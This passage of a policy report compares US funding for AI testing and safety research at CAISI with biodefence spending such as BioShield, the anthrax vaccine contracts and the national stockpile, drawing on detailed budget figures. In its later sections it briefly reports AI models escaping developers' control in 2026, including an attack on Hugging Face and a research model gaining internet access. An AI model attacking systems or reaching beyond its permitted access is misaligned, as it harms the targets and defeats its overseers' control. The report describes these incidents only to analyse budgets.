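If lobbying affected AI budgets about as much as Hegde and Sampat found for rare diseases, it would explain very little of the gap between the Pentagon's drone group and CAISI. An effect of 15% would turn $10 million into $11.5 million. To produce even the smaller ratio of 23 to one, lobbying would have to raise funding by a compounding 15% a year for more than 22 years, and their data give no reason to think the effect compounds. But the medical estimates are probably too low for drones, because weapons makers have more at stake than patients' charities and sell to a department whose purchases don't go through scientific peer review. The estimates may be more accurate for alignment research, which scientists would review much as they review medical research.

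Committee seats probably matter here too. A university that wanted an alignment laboratory would be more likely to get one if its senator helped to write the bill that funds CAISI. As with academic earmarks, the senator's influence might determine where the laboratory went without increasing total funding.

The measure of need, dollars per death, carries over least well to AI risks. Loss of control has killed nobody, so funding it in proportion to deaths would give it nothing. Misuse already has victims, including people cheated by fake dating apps. If advocates persuaded officials to allocate AI safety money according to recorded harm, money would probably shift from misalignment towards fraud and cybercrime.

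Astronomers faced a similar difficulty, but they could estimate the risk of an impact by counting asteroids. AI experts disagree far too much for an estimate to settle an argument. Advocates could instead count containment failures, such as the attack on Hugging Face. Officials would understand that measure, but the companies that look hardest for failures and report them most honestly would seem the most dangerous.

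Gilens and colleagues' surveys leave some room for hope about voters. Most people probably approve of preventing AI disasters in the abstract, as they do of preventing floods. To give a politician credit, they would need to hear about a particular success and know who was responsible. Testing is better suited to providing such examples than theoretical research, because a government tester can sometimes point to a dangerous defect that a company fixed before release. A senator could claim some credit for the fix if the company and the security agencies allowed people to discuss it publicly.

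## Biodefence and pandemic preparedness as a comparison

Governments protect people from dangerous germs partly by buying products, such as vaccines and drugs, and partly by paying for work that few companies sell, such as tracking outbreaks and staffing local health departments. Both address the same kinds of hazards, and often the same outbreak, so if the products are much better funded than this work, fear of disease can't be the whole reason. Officials may still have good grounds for spending more on one than the other, but this comparison is much closer than the one between drones and CAISI.

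### From the anthrax letters to a guaranteed market

In autumn 2001, somebody posted powdered anthrax spores to two senators' offices and several news organisations. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. Federal spending on civilian biodefence rose from well under $1 billion in 2001 to about $4 billion in 2002. This prompt increase is what the threat explanation predicts, and it came before there was much of a biodefence industry.

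Officials then had to find companies to make products that nobody normally buys, such as anthrax vaccine. The Project BioShield Act of July 2004 was meant to solve this by guaranteeing a market, according to *Project Bioshield* (2007), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office. The Act authorised $5.6 billion over ten years and let the government sign a purchase contract up to eight years before it expected the product to be licensed. The products would go into the Strategic National Stockpile, the federal reserve of emergency medicines and supplies.

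BioShield money can only go towards threats for which the Department of Homeland Security has made a "material threat determination", a formal finding that the agent could endanger the country. The department has made one for anthrax, smallpox, botulism and Ebola, but it could hardly do so for an undiscovered virus. The law itself therefore favoured known weapons over unknown diseases, regardless of any later lobbying.

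In December 2006 the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act gave the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) a new preparedness office, now called the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR). The act also set up the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA) as part of ASPR. BARDA pays for the late-stage trials and manufacturing work that a small company can't afford. A typical medical countermeasure, meaning a vaccine, drug or test for a public health emergency, starts with a research grant from the NIH and then moves to BARDA. BioShield buys the first supply, and the stockpile's own budget pays to replace it when it expires. By March 2026 this support had led to 110 approvals and clearances by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), according to ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026).

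Expiry matters a great deal to suppliers because a vaccine that lasts three or four years needs buying again even if nobody has used it.

### Emergent and VaxGen

BioThrax, for many years the only licensed anthrax vaccine in the United States, dates from the 1950s. A state-owned laboratory in Michigan made it until 1998, when the state sold the business to a private company that became part of Emergent BioSolutions. The main customer was the Pentagon, which had no other supplier. Scientific American's *Anthrax vaccine*, a critical post from the magazine's former blog network, recounts how the Pentagon rescued the struggling company in 1999, partly by raising the price it paid from $4.36 to $10.64 a dose. The vaccine required six doses over 18 months and then a yearly booster, and hundreds of service members refused it.

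After the letters, federal scientists wanted a vaccine that needed no more than three doses. VaxGen, a small Californian company, had been working on one since 2002 with about $100 million in federal grants. In November 2004 HHS awarded it $877.5 million for 75 million doses, enough for 25 million people. This was BioShield's first and largest contract. VaxGen had to start delivering within two years and would not be paid until it did.

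Emergent's executives saw the contract as a threat to the company's existence. *Newspaper says lobbying helped sink anthrax vaccine* (2007), from CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious disease news service, summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation of the company's response. Emergent nearly tripled its lobbying budget in 2004, and by June 2007 it had paid 52 lobbyists a total of $5.29 million. VaxGen spent $720,000 on six lobbyists. Emergent's lobbyists included Jerome Hauer, who had run emergency preparedness at HHS, and two former aides to Vice President Dick Cheney. In 2003, while still in government, Hauer had called a new vaccine a better long-range option than making more BioThrax.

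The lobbyists argued, correctly, that civilians had no protection until a stockpile existed and that VaxGen had never shown it could deliver. They also said that Emergent might stop making its vaccine if the government did not buy some for civilians, which was partly a threat.

In the spring of 2005 VaxGen discovered that an aluminium additive meant to strengthen its vaccine was weakening it. The company needed time and money. Noreen Hynes, who headed the HHS office in charge of BioShield products, asked to pay VaxGen part of the contract in advance. The law allowed up to 10%, or about $88 million, but Hynes told the newspaper that officials "at the highest level" refused. Meanwhile HHS ordered 10 million doses from Emergent. In December 2006 the FDA would not let VaxGen begin its next trial because it doubted the vaccine's stability (CIDRAP, *HHS cancels VaxGen anthrax vaccine contract*,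 2006). HHS cancelled the contract the next day.

Lobbying was probably not the main cause of the failure. GAO found that HHS signed the contract while the vaccine was at an early stage, and that even a large manufacturer could not have met the timetable. VaxGen's managers knew their chances were poor but accepted the contract anyway, partly because they had few other ways to raise money. Neither the company nor the FDA knew at first what evidence the vaccine would need for emergency use. An HHS spokesman blamed the company's "poor performance", and the department called the failure "not excusable" in a letter quoted in News On 6's *Government yanks VaxGen's contract to produce new anthrax vaccine* (2006).

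Philip Russell, a vaccine specialist and former senior biodefence official, disagreed. He thought VaxGen would probably have fixed the vaccine with a little more time, and that politics had driven the cancellation. VaxGen also told GAO that the government's stopgap purchases of BioThrax had raised the standard its own product had to meet. Lobbyists may well have made officials less willing to wait for a fix, although they did not cause the vaccine's instability.

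Emergent's spokeswoman said the lobbying "ultimately served the national interest", because without it civilians might have had no anthrax vaccine. This defence is stronger than it may sound, because by the end of 2006 Emergent had delivered a licensed vaccine and VaxGen had not.

In September 2007 HHS gave Emergent a $400 million contract for 18.75 million doses. According to the Scientific American post, the vaccine cost $46 million to produce in 2009 and brought in a profit of $217 million. The $217 million is probably sales rather than profit, but even then Emergent kept about 79% of its sales after paying for production. At a similar margin, Emergent would have kept $316 million of the 2007 contract after production costs, so $5.29 million of lobbying would have paid for itself if it raised the chance of winning the contract by 1.7 percentage points.

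The new contract cost the government about $21 a dose, or $128 for a person who had all six. VaxGen had agreed to charge $11.70 a dose, about $35 a person, but it could not supply the vaccine. The difference in price was therefore not simply a loss to the government.

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) estimated that VaxGen lost about $175 million of its own money, and thought that fear of such losses had kept large drug companies from bidding. VaxGen stopped work on the vaccine in 2007 and sold the technology to Emergent the following year for $2 million. In 2011 Emergent won a five-year contract worth up to $1.25 billion for 44.75 million doses of BioThrax (Powers, 2011, *Emergent BioSolutions Lands $1.25B BioThrax Contract*). It won another worth up to $1.1 billion in 2016.

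### Anthrax vaccine and masks

In March 2021 the New York Times reported that Emergent's anthrax vaccines had taken nearly half of the stockpile's budget over the previous decade. Becker's Hospital Review's *US to audit Strategic National Stockpile after New York Times investigation* (2021) also gives the share as "more than half" in one place, but nearly half fits the contracts better, since the 2011 contract comes to $250 million a year out of a budget of about $500 million. After interviewing more than 60 people and obtaining over 40,000 pages of documents, the newspaper concluded that the financial interests of a few companies had largely driven purchases. Masks and other protective equipment repeatedly lost out.

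The stockpile handed out tens of millions of N95 masks during the 2009 H1N1 flu pandemic, and the government never fully replaced them. In early 2020 it held about 12 million usable masks. Officials thought health workers might need up to 3.5 billion in a year of a severe pandemic.

If the $250 million a year spent on the anthrax vaccine had gone to masks instead, it would have bought 250 million a year at $1 each. Masks also expire, after about five years, so the stockpile would have held about 1.25 billion of them. That is a hundred times as many as it actually held, but only a little over a third of the need.

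Some mask makers are far larger than Emergent, but they sell regularly to hospitals and builders and do not depend on the stockpile, so they had little reason to hire 52 lobbyists over it. How hard a supplier lobbies seems to depend less on its size than on how much of its income comes from a single buyer, which is close to what Olson's reasoning predicts.

The strongest reply to the New York Times is that the government had formally assessed anthrax as a threat. The spores are stable and fairly easy to spread, and the United States had just suffered an attack with them, so buying a vaccine would have been reasonable even if nobody had lobbied for it. An Emergent BioSolutions position paper on renewing the 2006 act adds that very few companies make such products because they have no commercial market, and that Congress has underfunded the whole stockpile. Dawn O'Connell, who ran ASPR under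 President Biden, also called the stockpile chronically underfunded. In this account, masks ran short because the budget was too small to cover everything.

This explains why the government bought anthrax vaccine better than it explains how much it bought, because a formal assessment can establish that a danger is serious without establishing that it deserves half the budget. In 2007 GAO found that more than $100 million of vaccine a year could expire unused. The Pentagon was vaccinating troops with the same product and could have used the stockpile's older doses first. Officials cited problems with funding, liability and shipping, which GAO thought they could overcome, though perhaps only with new legislation. An agency thinking only about the threat would have tried hard to get the older doses to the Pentagon. Emergent had no reason to want this, since it could sell the government replacements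 for expired doses.

Emergent's hold on the stockpile did not last, however. ASPR's 2026 plan includes $30 million a year to maintain the stock of CYFENDUS, Emergent's newer anthrax vaccine, about an eighth of what the 2011 contract provided. BARDA may buy more. The company still supplies other products, and *Emergent BioSolutions Gets $60m in Smallpox Contracts* (Baker, 2026) reports an order of about $54 million for a treatment for bad reactions to smallpox vaccine. But the decline in anthrax vaccine funding is evidence against the idea that funding lasts wherever a supplier wants it to.

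### Work without a steady buyer

State and local health departments employ the people who notice an unusual cluster of illness, trace its source and run vaccination clinics. Their main federal grant for emergencies fell from more than $900 million in 2003 to about $735 million in 2023, a cut of roughly half after inflation. A similar programme for hospitals shrank from about $515 million to about $305 million. BioShield averaged $560 million a year in its first decade and got $850 million for 2026, an increase that roughly matches inflation since the middle of that decade. This comparison slightly overstates the difference because the grants were at their peak in 2003, soon after the anthrax letters.

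The biodefence case still supports the prediction that funding outlasts public fear where there are suppliers. But health departments and hospitals are organised too, with national associations and employees in every congressional district. At least in its simple form, the constituency view predicts that they would defend their grants better than a single company in Maryland defends a vaccine. One difference is that a hospital gets only a small part of its income from the preparedness grant and would rather use its lobbyists on Medicare payments.

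By contrast, many companies could develop vaccines against unknown viruses, but nobody can promise to buy a vaccine for a disease that may never appear. BARDA has a division for influenza and emerging diseases but no dedicated, predictable budget for the emerging ones. Money for that work has come mainly from emergency laws passed after Ebola, Zika and Covid-19, according to Reiling (2026) of the Global Health Technologies Coalition, which lobbies for research on neglected diseases. BARDA and its partners think the work needs $775 million.

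BARDA can use a prize to pay for such work without promising to buy anything. In August 2026 it increased a prize for antiviral drugs that work against whole families of viruses to $150 million. ASPR's *BARDA Announces SMART Antiviral Prize Concept Stage Winners* (2026) lists the first nine winners, who get $2.5 million each. Seven are universities or other non-profit institutions and two are companies. No supplier depended on the prize for its survival, so it is a small counterexample to the idea that money goes only where a company is already selling.

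### Emergency money and its decline

Congress usually pays for pandemics after they have started. It approved about $7.7 billion for H1N1 flu in 2009 and $5.4 billion for Ebola in December 2014. When Zika spread through the Americas in 2016, Congress took more than seven months to provide $1.1 billion in response to the White House's request. In the meantime, officials moved over $500 million of unspent Ebola money to the fight against Zika. For Covid-19, HHS received close to half a trillion dollars in about a year.

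The threat explanation accounts for this part of the record best, because these sums followed the danger much more closely than they followed lobbying. H1N1 turned out milder than officials had feared, and the money for it stopped. Ebola killed very few people in the United States but frightened a great many, and it got almost as much money as H1N1.

Congress's later cuts are more revealing. In March 2024, Congress took back $4.3 billion of Covid-19 money. Axios (2024) reported that the cuts might fall on genetic sequencing of viruses and on contact tracing. The same package increased funding for BARDA by $65 million and for the stockpile by $15 million. Funding for products rose while funding for surveillance was at risk, even though both had been used against the same virus. In 2025, HHS tried to cancel about $11 billion more in pandemic grants to state and local health departments.

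President Biden's advisers had hoped to break this cycle. In September 2021 the White House published a plan to spend $65.3 billion over seven to ten years, which it compared to the Apollo programme. It wanted the country to be able to design, test and produce a vaccine against almost any virus within months. The administration sought the first $15 billion through that year's reconciliation bill, but the House cut the amount heavily and the Senate did not pass the bill.

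The White House then asked for more, setting out a request for $88.2 billion in *The Biden Administration's historic investment in pandemic preparedness and biodefense* (2022), but Congress did not provide it. A year later HHS asked for $20 billion over five years and did not get that either. Congress did create a White House office to coordinate pandemic preparedness in December 2022, but by the middle of 2025 the office had almost no staff.

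The failure fits poorly with the view that organised beneficiaries decide. About $40 billion of the $88.2 billion would have gone to developing and manufacturing countermeasures, so drug companies stood to gain far more than Emergent ever did. Fading fear explains the failure somewhat better, since most Americans wanted to stop thinking about Covid-19 by March 2022. Procedure also mattered, because the first request depended on a bill that needed every Democratic senator's vote, and those senators were arguing about much larger items in it.

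### What officials think they need

Every year ASPR is supposed to estimate what the country should spend on medical countermeasures. The *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2024) estimated that $79.5 billion was needed for 2023 to 2027. If funding stayed at the 2023 level, the shortfall would be $46.4 billion. Anthrax accounted for about $1.3 billion of the total need, or less than 2%. Almost $20 billion was for BARDA's work on technologies that could be used against many threats.

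The estimate ignores competing claims on the budget, so it shows officials' priorities when they did not have to make trade-offs. The agencies that wrote it would also receive the money, which gives them a reason to set the total high. The division between programmes is probably more informative than the total. Officials judged that most of the unmet need was for flexible technology rather than for the products with the most determined sellers.

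On ASPR's website, the *2023-2027 PHEMCE Multiyear Budget* gives different numbers for the same five years, with a need of $71.1 billion and a gap of $37.9 billion. The NIH accounts for nearly all of the difference, with $8.5 billion of extra need in the printed plan and $442 million on the website. The printed plan includes an NIH programme to develop a vaccine for at least one member of each virus family known to infect people, so that scientists could quickly adapt it to a new virus in the same family. The website's lower estimate seems to leave out most of this programme. If so, the NIH's work on unknown viruses was dropped from the official estimate of need before Congress had to decide whether to fund it.

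The estimate released in July 2026 is $66.9 billion for 2025 to 2029, with a gap of $33.5 billion. ASPR describes this as $4 billion less than last time, which matches only the lower of the two earlier totals. BARDA accounts for $27.9 billion of the gap and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal agency that tracks outbreaks, for about $1.1 billion. The estimate covers only work connected with medical countermeasures and leaves out most of what health departments do to get them to patients, so the CDC's small share does not mean surveillance is nearly fully funded. In CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump*, Prashant Yadav of the Council on Foreign Relations said the plan lacked a cohesive strategy for preparedness.

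### The mRNA cancellations

On 5 August 2025 HHS announced that BARDA would end 22 messenger RNA (mRNA) vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. These vaccines give the body genetic instructions to make a harmless piece of a virus. Manufacturers can redesign them quickly, which makes them attractive against a new disease. The decision affected Pfizer, Sanofi, AstraZeneca, Moderna and the flu vaccine maker CSL Seqirus. The department had already revoked a contract of nearly $600 million with Moderna for a bird flu vaccine in May, according to The Cancer Letter's *HHS halts nearly $500M in mRNA-related vaccine contracts*.

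Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, said the data showed that mRNA vaccines "fail to protect effectively" against infections such as Covid-19 and flu. He wanted to move the money to whole-virus vaccines and other technologies that would keep working as viruses mutated. Protection against catching Covid-19 did fade within months, but the mRNA vaccines protected people much better against severe illness and death, and preventing those is mainly what a government wants from a vaccine in a pandemic. Madad argued in *Why Defunding mRNA Vaccine Research Is a Catastrophic Mistake* that the decision put millions of lives at risk. A year later the FDA, which Kennedy also oversees, approved an mRNA flu vaccine from Moderna (Pecci, 2026, *FDA nod is just the first hurdle*).

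The loss of these projects suggests that a large industry cannot always protect its funding. Supporters of the constituency view can answer that the stakes were small for most of the companies. The 22 projects averaged about $23 million, which is trivial for Pfizer, and several were proposals that had not yet won an award. A drug company also has other business before the health secretary, including drug approvals and prices, so it may not want a quarrel over $23 million.

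That answer explains Moderna's case less well. The company had revenue of about $3.2 billion in 2024, so a contract of nearly $600 million mattered to it, but it lost the contract anyway.

Alternatively, a different group may have won. People who distrust vaccines are organised, they had supported Kennedy, and they cared more about mRNA than most voters did. They gained no money from the cancellations, so they are not a constituency in the sense this report uses, but they could reward and punish officials. Kennedy had also criticised vaccines for years before taking office, and his own beliefs alone may explain the decision.

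How the decisions were made also mattered. Emergent's lobbyists worked on Congress and the White House over several years, whereas Kennedy could end contracts by himself. Suppliers with allies on an appropriations committee can protect a budget line and still be unable to protect each project it funds. BARDA kept its budget, and Emory University, which lost an mRNA contract in 2025, was one of the winners of the 2026 antiviral prize.

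### A lapsed law and steady appropriations

The 2006 preparedness act needs renewing every few years. Congress renewed it in 2013 and 2019 but let much of it lapse after September 2023, although many organised groups wanted it renewed. The Alliance for Biosecurity is the suppliers' trade group. Its *Joins Over 115 Organizations in Calling for Bipartisan Reauthorization* describes a letter to congressional leaders from more than 115 organisations, including Emergent, GSK and the smallpox drug maker SIGA. The US Chamber of Commerce also supported renewal, and in November 2024 more than 110 organisations called for it again, including the main biotechnology association and the medical schools.

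The two parties disagreed about drug prices and shortages, which some members wanted to address in the same bill. The biotechnology association BIO supported renewal but was pleased that a Senate version left out price controls on drugs developed with federal help. The industry was therefore also defending its freedom from such controls, which it valued more than the act. A compromise was included in a large spending bill in December 2024, but Elon Musk and Donald Trump attacked the bill and Congress dropped its health provisions. In 2026 Representatives Neal Dunn and Lori Trahan began drafting another version.

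The authorisation lapsed, but the appropriations continued. BioShield received $780 million in 2022, $820 million in 2023 and $825 million in both 2024 and 2025, according to Alliance for Biosecurity (2025). The alliance asked for $1 billion for 2026, and Congress provided $850 million. The suppliers got neither the law nor the increase they wanted, but they kept a budget line that changed very little from year to year. The lapse did leave them with less certainty, since several legal powers now depended on short extensions attached to spending bills.

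Congress provided $3.7 billion for ASPR in 2026, including $1 billion each for BARDA and the stockpile, according to a summary by the Senate Appropriations Committee. The White House had wanted $750 million for the stockpile, and Congress added the other $250 million. Suppliers have more influence in Congress than in the budget office, though members who remembered the mask shortage may have needed no persuading.

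The House bill for 2027 would partly continue the pattern. According to the House Appropriations Committee, it would add $105 million for developing and buying medical countermeasures and bar purchases of Chinese supplies for the stockpile. The committee presents the ban as both a security measure and help for American manufacturers. R&D World reports that the bill would raise funding for BioShield and the stockpile but cut the hospital preparedness programme by $237 million, leaving little of it. ASPR as a whole would lose $44 million.

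The products and the hospital programme are in the same agency and the same bill, so comparing them is close to fair, unlike comparing drones with CAISI. The CDC is a less clear case. The House would cut its total budget by $1 billion, to $8.1 billion, but add $184 million for readiness and emerging threats, which pays for work that has few suppliers. Members wrote the bill in a year with a hantavirus outbreak and an Ebola epidemic in Africa, and fear of these may explain the increase. The Senate has its own version, and the two chambers have not yet agreed on a final bill.

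### What AI shares with biodefence

Part of the AI problem is biodefence. If AI helps somebody make a pathogen, the response would come from BARDA, the stockpile and the health departments, and money to counter that kind of misuse would go to the existing biodefence suppliers. Officials who wanted to prepare for AI-assisted attacks might therefore find it easier to buy more vaccine than to pay for people who could spot an outbreak early.

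AI has the same split between products, such as monitoring software and testing contracts, and work without a steady buyer, such as recording incidents and training government testers. Testing could bring the repeat sales that made anthrax vaccine so profitable, because companies release new models every few months and testers learn little about a new model from tests of an earlier one.

Anthrax had a formal material threat determination, which gave officials a legal reason to buy and gave Emergent an answer to its critics. No such finding exists for an AI system that people can't stop, and experts disagree so much that one would be hard to write. Loss of control also hasn't had a supplier like Emergent, which depended on a single government customer and would fight for every order. The AI companies have other customers and a great deal of money. In that respect they resemble Pfizer, which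 gave up a small federal project without much of a fight.

AI companies build the systems that might escape control, whereas drug companies did not create anthrax. A company that sells AI safety products might also build those systems, or depend on business from companies that do. AI companies could therefore be less reliable supporters of safety than Emergent was of vaccine, because stronger evidence of the danger would help them sell safety products but hurt their main business.

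The science is also less ready for AI than for biodefence. When VaxGen failed, the government could fall back on a licensed vaccine from the 1950s, although it was awkward and expensive. Nobody yet has even a poor product that works for AI systems much more capable than their overseers, so a guaranteed market like BioShield's might only attract companies that promise more than they can deliver, as VaxGen did.

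## United States money for testing AI models and for safety research

CAISI, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, has had much the same appropriation ever since. Congress gave it up to $10 million for fiscal year 2024 and the same for 2026. Inflation between those years reduced what the money could buy, and the office's job became harder as AI models became far more capable.

Its remit has changed more than its budget. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, shifted its focus to national security risks and foreign AI, and it became CAISI. In autumn 2026 the administration, which now calls AI "super intelligence", renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Most of the 2027 budget papers call it CAISI.

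### Reconciling the published figures

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that wants a larger CAISI, puts CAISI's current budget at $15 million. Of that, $5 million is half of a $10 million loan, spread over 2025 and 2026, from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for upgrades to government technology. So $15 million is a fair estimate of what CAISI could spend in 2026, but $10 million is a better estimate of what Congress provides each year. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) still reported the budget as $10 million in November.

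Sources also differ on the 2027 request for CAISI. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* adds $16 million to a base of $11 million, for a total of $27 million. *NIST Budget Update*, by NIST officials Gates and Szakal (2026), shows an increase from $11 million to $28 million.

The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026) helps to explain the difference. NIST's whole AI budget would rise by $17.0 million, with $16.053 million in new money for CAISI and $0.947 million to adjust for higher pay and prices. Gates and Szakal probably counted the adjustment twice, once in the base, which turned $10 million into $11 million, and once in the increase. $10 million, $0.947 million and $16.053 million add up to exactly $27 million, which makes this likely, although the adjustment was meant for all of NIST's AI work. If so, the White House wanted to give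 CAISI $27 million, 2.7 times what Congress had provided for 2026.

CAISI is only part of NIST's work on AI. Federal Budget IQ quotes the 2026 spending agreement as directing "no less than $55,000,000" to that work, and NIST puts the figure at $56 million. The money that doesn't go to CAISI pays for standards, guidelines and research on how to measure AI systems' performance.

NIST committed only about $38 million of the $51 million Congress provided for its AI work in 2025. It then planned to commit $70 million in 2026, $14 million more than its new appropriation. This gives some support to the view that readiness limits spending. But there was a federal hiring freeze in 2025, and the figures cover all of NIST's AI work, so CAISI may have had plenty of uses for its own share.

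### What CAISI's tasks would cost

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave CAISI a long list of tasks. IFP sorted them into four groups and estimated the yearly cost of each:

- $3.5 million to bring AI experts into government
- $24.6 million to develop tests and standards
- $13.7 million to run the tests and keep track of AI progress
- $10.2 million to share the results and work with industry and other countries

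That comes to $52 million. Managers, support staff, overheads, outside contracts and computing bring the total to $84 million, roughly the price of one F-35 fighter.

IFP has an interest in a high estimate, and it priced every task on the list without asking whether each was worth doing. But some of its assumptions are modest. It set computing at 8% of staff and overhead costs, or slightly less than $6 million a year. Anthropic spent that much on computing and infrastructure about every 75 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. CAISI doesn't train frontier models, so it needs far less, but $6 million would not pay for many large experiments.

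IFP also estimated that a minimal CAISI would cost $26 million a year, close to the $27 million the White House requested. This version could test models for help with cyberattacks and with chemical and biological weapons, and could examine Chinese models for propaganda and hidden flaws. It would be too small to work with the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for long-range research. The Action Plan called for CAISI to join DARPA in research on interpreting AI systems, controlling them and making them robust. At about the requested budget, then, some of the work most relevant to loss of control would be among the first to be cut.

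Congress has not matched the request. The House science committee's bill proposes $20 million a year for CAISI, $7 million less. Its sponsor, the California Republican Jay Obernolte, mainly wanted to establish the office in law, according to Roll Call. That would make it harder for a later administration to abolish, which may matter more to CAISI than a few million dollars.

IFP suggests several ways to raise money outside the appropriation. One is the EPIC Act, a bill before Congress that would create a foundation through which companies and philanthropies could support NIST's work. Philanthropies could afford this, since Coefficient Giving's commitments in August 2026 alone would cover IFP's $84 million four times over. But if companies also gave, CAISI might depend partly on the firms whose models it tests.

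NIST's leaders could also move money to CAISI from their main research account. IFP estimates that about 70% of that account is flexible. If the estimate is right, CAISI's small budget is partly the administration's choice, because it could have expanded CAISI considerably without waiting for Congress by taking money from other laboratories.

### Earmarks and manufacturing centres

NIST, CAISI's parent agency, also has two programmes with obvious local beneficiaries. One consists of earmarks that Congress puts in NIST's budget for outside projects. The other is the Hollings Manufacturing Extension Partnership, a national network of centres that advise small and medium-sized manufacturers. The table gives Gates and Szakal's figures in millions of dollars.

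| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 request | 2027 House bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST laboratories, including CAISI | 857.2 | 843.9 | 729.2 | 725.4 |
| Earmarks | 0 | 663.2 | 0 | 274.6 |
| Manufacturing Extension Partnership | 175.0 | 175.0 | 0 | 175.0 |
| Manufacturing USA research institutes | 37.0 | 37.0 | 37.0 | 37.0 |
| NIST's own buildings | 87.8 | 128.0 | 87.8 | 87.8 |
| Total | 1,157.0 | 1,847.1 | 854.0 | 1,299.8 |

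The 2026 earmarks were $405.3 million in the research account and $257.9 million for construction outside NIST. Together they were 66 times as large as CAISI's appropriation. Earmarks made up nearly all of the large increase in NIST's budget that year, and its laboratories got slightly less than in 2025.

The manufacturing network is the better test of local interests, because the White House tried to close it. In 2025 it had nearly 1,400 experts at 450 locations. The House bill would keep its funding at $175 million, even though the House Appropriations Committee had $670 million less for the whole bill than Congress had provided for 2026. The same bill would cut the laboratories by 14%. The committee's Democrats praise the network for helping small manufacturers create and preserve jobs. A tenth of the network's money would have paid for CAISI's requested increase.

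This is what the constituency view predicts, but the earmarks fit it less well. They would fall by 59% from 2026, much more than the laboratories' funding. In 2025, a stopgap law covered the whole year, and there were no earmarks, but the laboratories kept their funding. Earmarks expire every year and members have to win them again, so they are less secure than a programme with a permanent budget line. The final drop may be smaller, because the House bill normally includes only representatives' projects, and senators add their own later.

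Earmarks and laboratories may compete directly for money. In the House bill, the account that funds both totals exactly $1 billion, so the committee may have fixed the total first. If it did, each dollar for a member's project meant a dollar less for NIST's scientists. The bill would also give the laboratories $3.8 million less than the White House wanted. The House could therefore give CAISI its full increase only by cutting other laboratory programmes more deeply than the White House proposed.

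The earmarks and the manufacturing network aren't meant to reduce dangers from AI, so their budgets don't show how seriously Congress takes those dangers. Members may also think the manufacturing centres do more good than CAISI would. Manufacturers pay fees for the advice, and states and other partners share the cost, which suggests the users value it. The network also dates from 1988, and established programmes are easier to defend than new spending.

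The White House's budget request fits the constituency view poorly. CAISI was the only part of NIST for which it sought a real increase. It proposed cutting quantum technology from $90 million to $62 million and biotechnology from $57.4 million to $38 million, though companies in both fields benefit from NIST's measurements. If organised beneficiaries had decided the request, those programmes should have done better than CAISI, which has few commercial clients. The pattern resembles Wilson's account of defence, in which presidents set the broad priorities and legislators protected particular places.

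### How NIST justifies the increase

To justify expanding CAISI, NIST first cites faster AI innovation, worldwide adoption of American AI and "technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". It then cites cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, and the capabilities and weaknesses of Chinese models. Of the new money, $11 million would pay for rapid testing of American and foreign systems, and the other $5 million would pay for research and published evaluations promoting AI that "protects free speech and American values".

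NIST's plans for AI and for its other laboratory programmes don't mention loss of control or misalignment. The testing is still of some use against these risks. A test of how well a model can break into computers also shows what the model could do if it escaped. A March presentation by NIST (2026) lists tests of how well AI agents withstand novel attacks, and the results could help developers keep their systems under control. But these tests use attacks from outsiders, and an agent that resists them may still pursue aims of its own.

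The staffing plan follows the same pattern. CAISI would gain 34 posts, including five AI research scientists, five evaluation scientists and two "senior cyber offense specialists". None of the job titles refers to alignment or control, although a research scientist might work on either.

The commercial justification is weak evidence of why officials chose CAISI. It fits the prediction that officials would defend safety work by appealing to established interests, and commercial gain is the kind of appeal that would count most. But promoting American industry is NIST's official mission, and NIST justifies almost everything in these terms. Even its fire research is for "continued leadership in resilience and fire research technologies amid growing global competition". The quantum programme has a similar commercial justification and would still lose nearly a third of its money.

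Advocates' wording may be more revealing, because some of them have said elsewhere what worries them. In April, 26 organisations wrote to the House appropriations committee to ask for more money for NIST's AI work (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). The signatories include the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction. The letter mentions potential risks and research on interpreting AI systems, but mostly emphasises American competitiveness and technological leadership, and leaves out loss of control. Some signatories presumably never worried about loss of control, while the others seem to have judged that mentioning it would not persuade appropriators.

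Few outsiders would gain much from the increase. About $5.1 million of the $16 million would pay for CAISI's new staff, and another $5.1 million would pay for outside research contracts and services. Universities and other grant recipients would get about $0.8 million. If one company won all the contracts and services at a 20% margin, it would make a profit of about $1 million a year, hardly enough to fund a serious lobbying campaign. Companies can have other reasons to support CAISI, such as wanting a government office that understands their products.

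### The incidents of 2026 as a test

The dates of the 2027 budget allow a rough comparison of how much officials wanted for CAISI before and after AI systems began to escape their developers' control. If perceived threats determine spending, officials should have wanted much more after these incidents, whereas if constituencies determine it, the incidents should have made little difference unless somebody stood to gain from the spending.

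The White House published its request in April, but according to IFP, officials had prepared it before the release of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, two models that were much better than earlier ones at carrying out large cyberattacks on their own. The House Appropriations Committee (2026) printed its subcommittee's draft on 24 April, and the full committee approved the bill in May. So both the request and the House bill came before OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had attacked Hugging Face.

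More incidents followed. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited access to the internet. That month Donald Trump asked the leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary agreement.

The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own bill on 12 November. The bill's summary lists about $1.1 billion for NIST, roughly $250 million more than the White House requested, but no separate figure for CAISI. The extra money could be for the manufacturing network, earmarks or laboratories. In its explanatory statement, the committee presents its support for AI research at NIST and other science agencies as a way to make America more competitive, much as NIST did in April.

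Even a large increase for CAISI in this bill would be hard to interpret. The text the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) printed on 12 November still has "June 2026" on its title page. Staff may have written most of it before the Hugging Face attack and changed little since, or they may have revised the amounts and forgotten to update the date.

By the start of December, Congress had not settled the 2027 amounts. Until it does, the stopgap law will probably keep CAISI's budget close to $10 million a year, as it was before the incidents.

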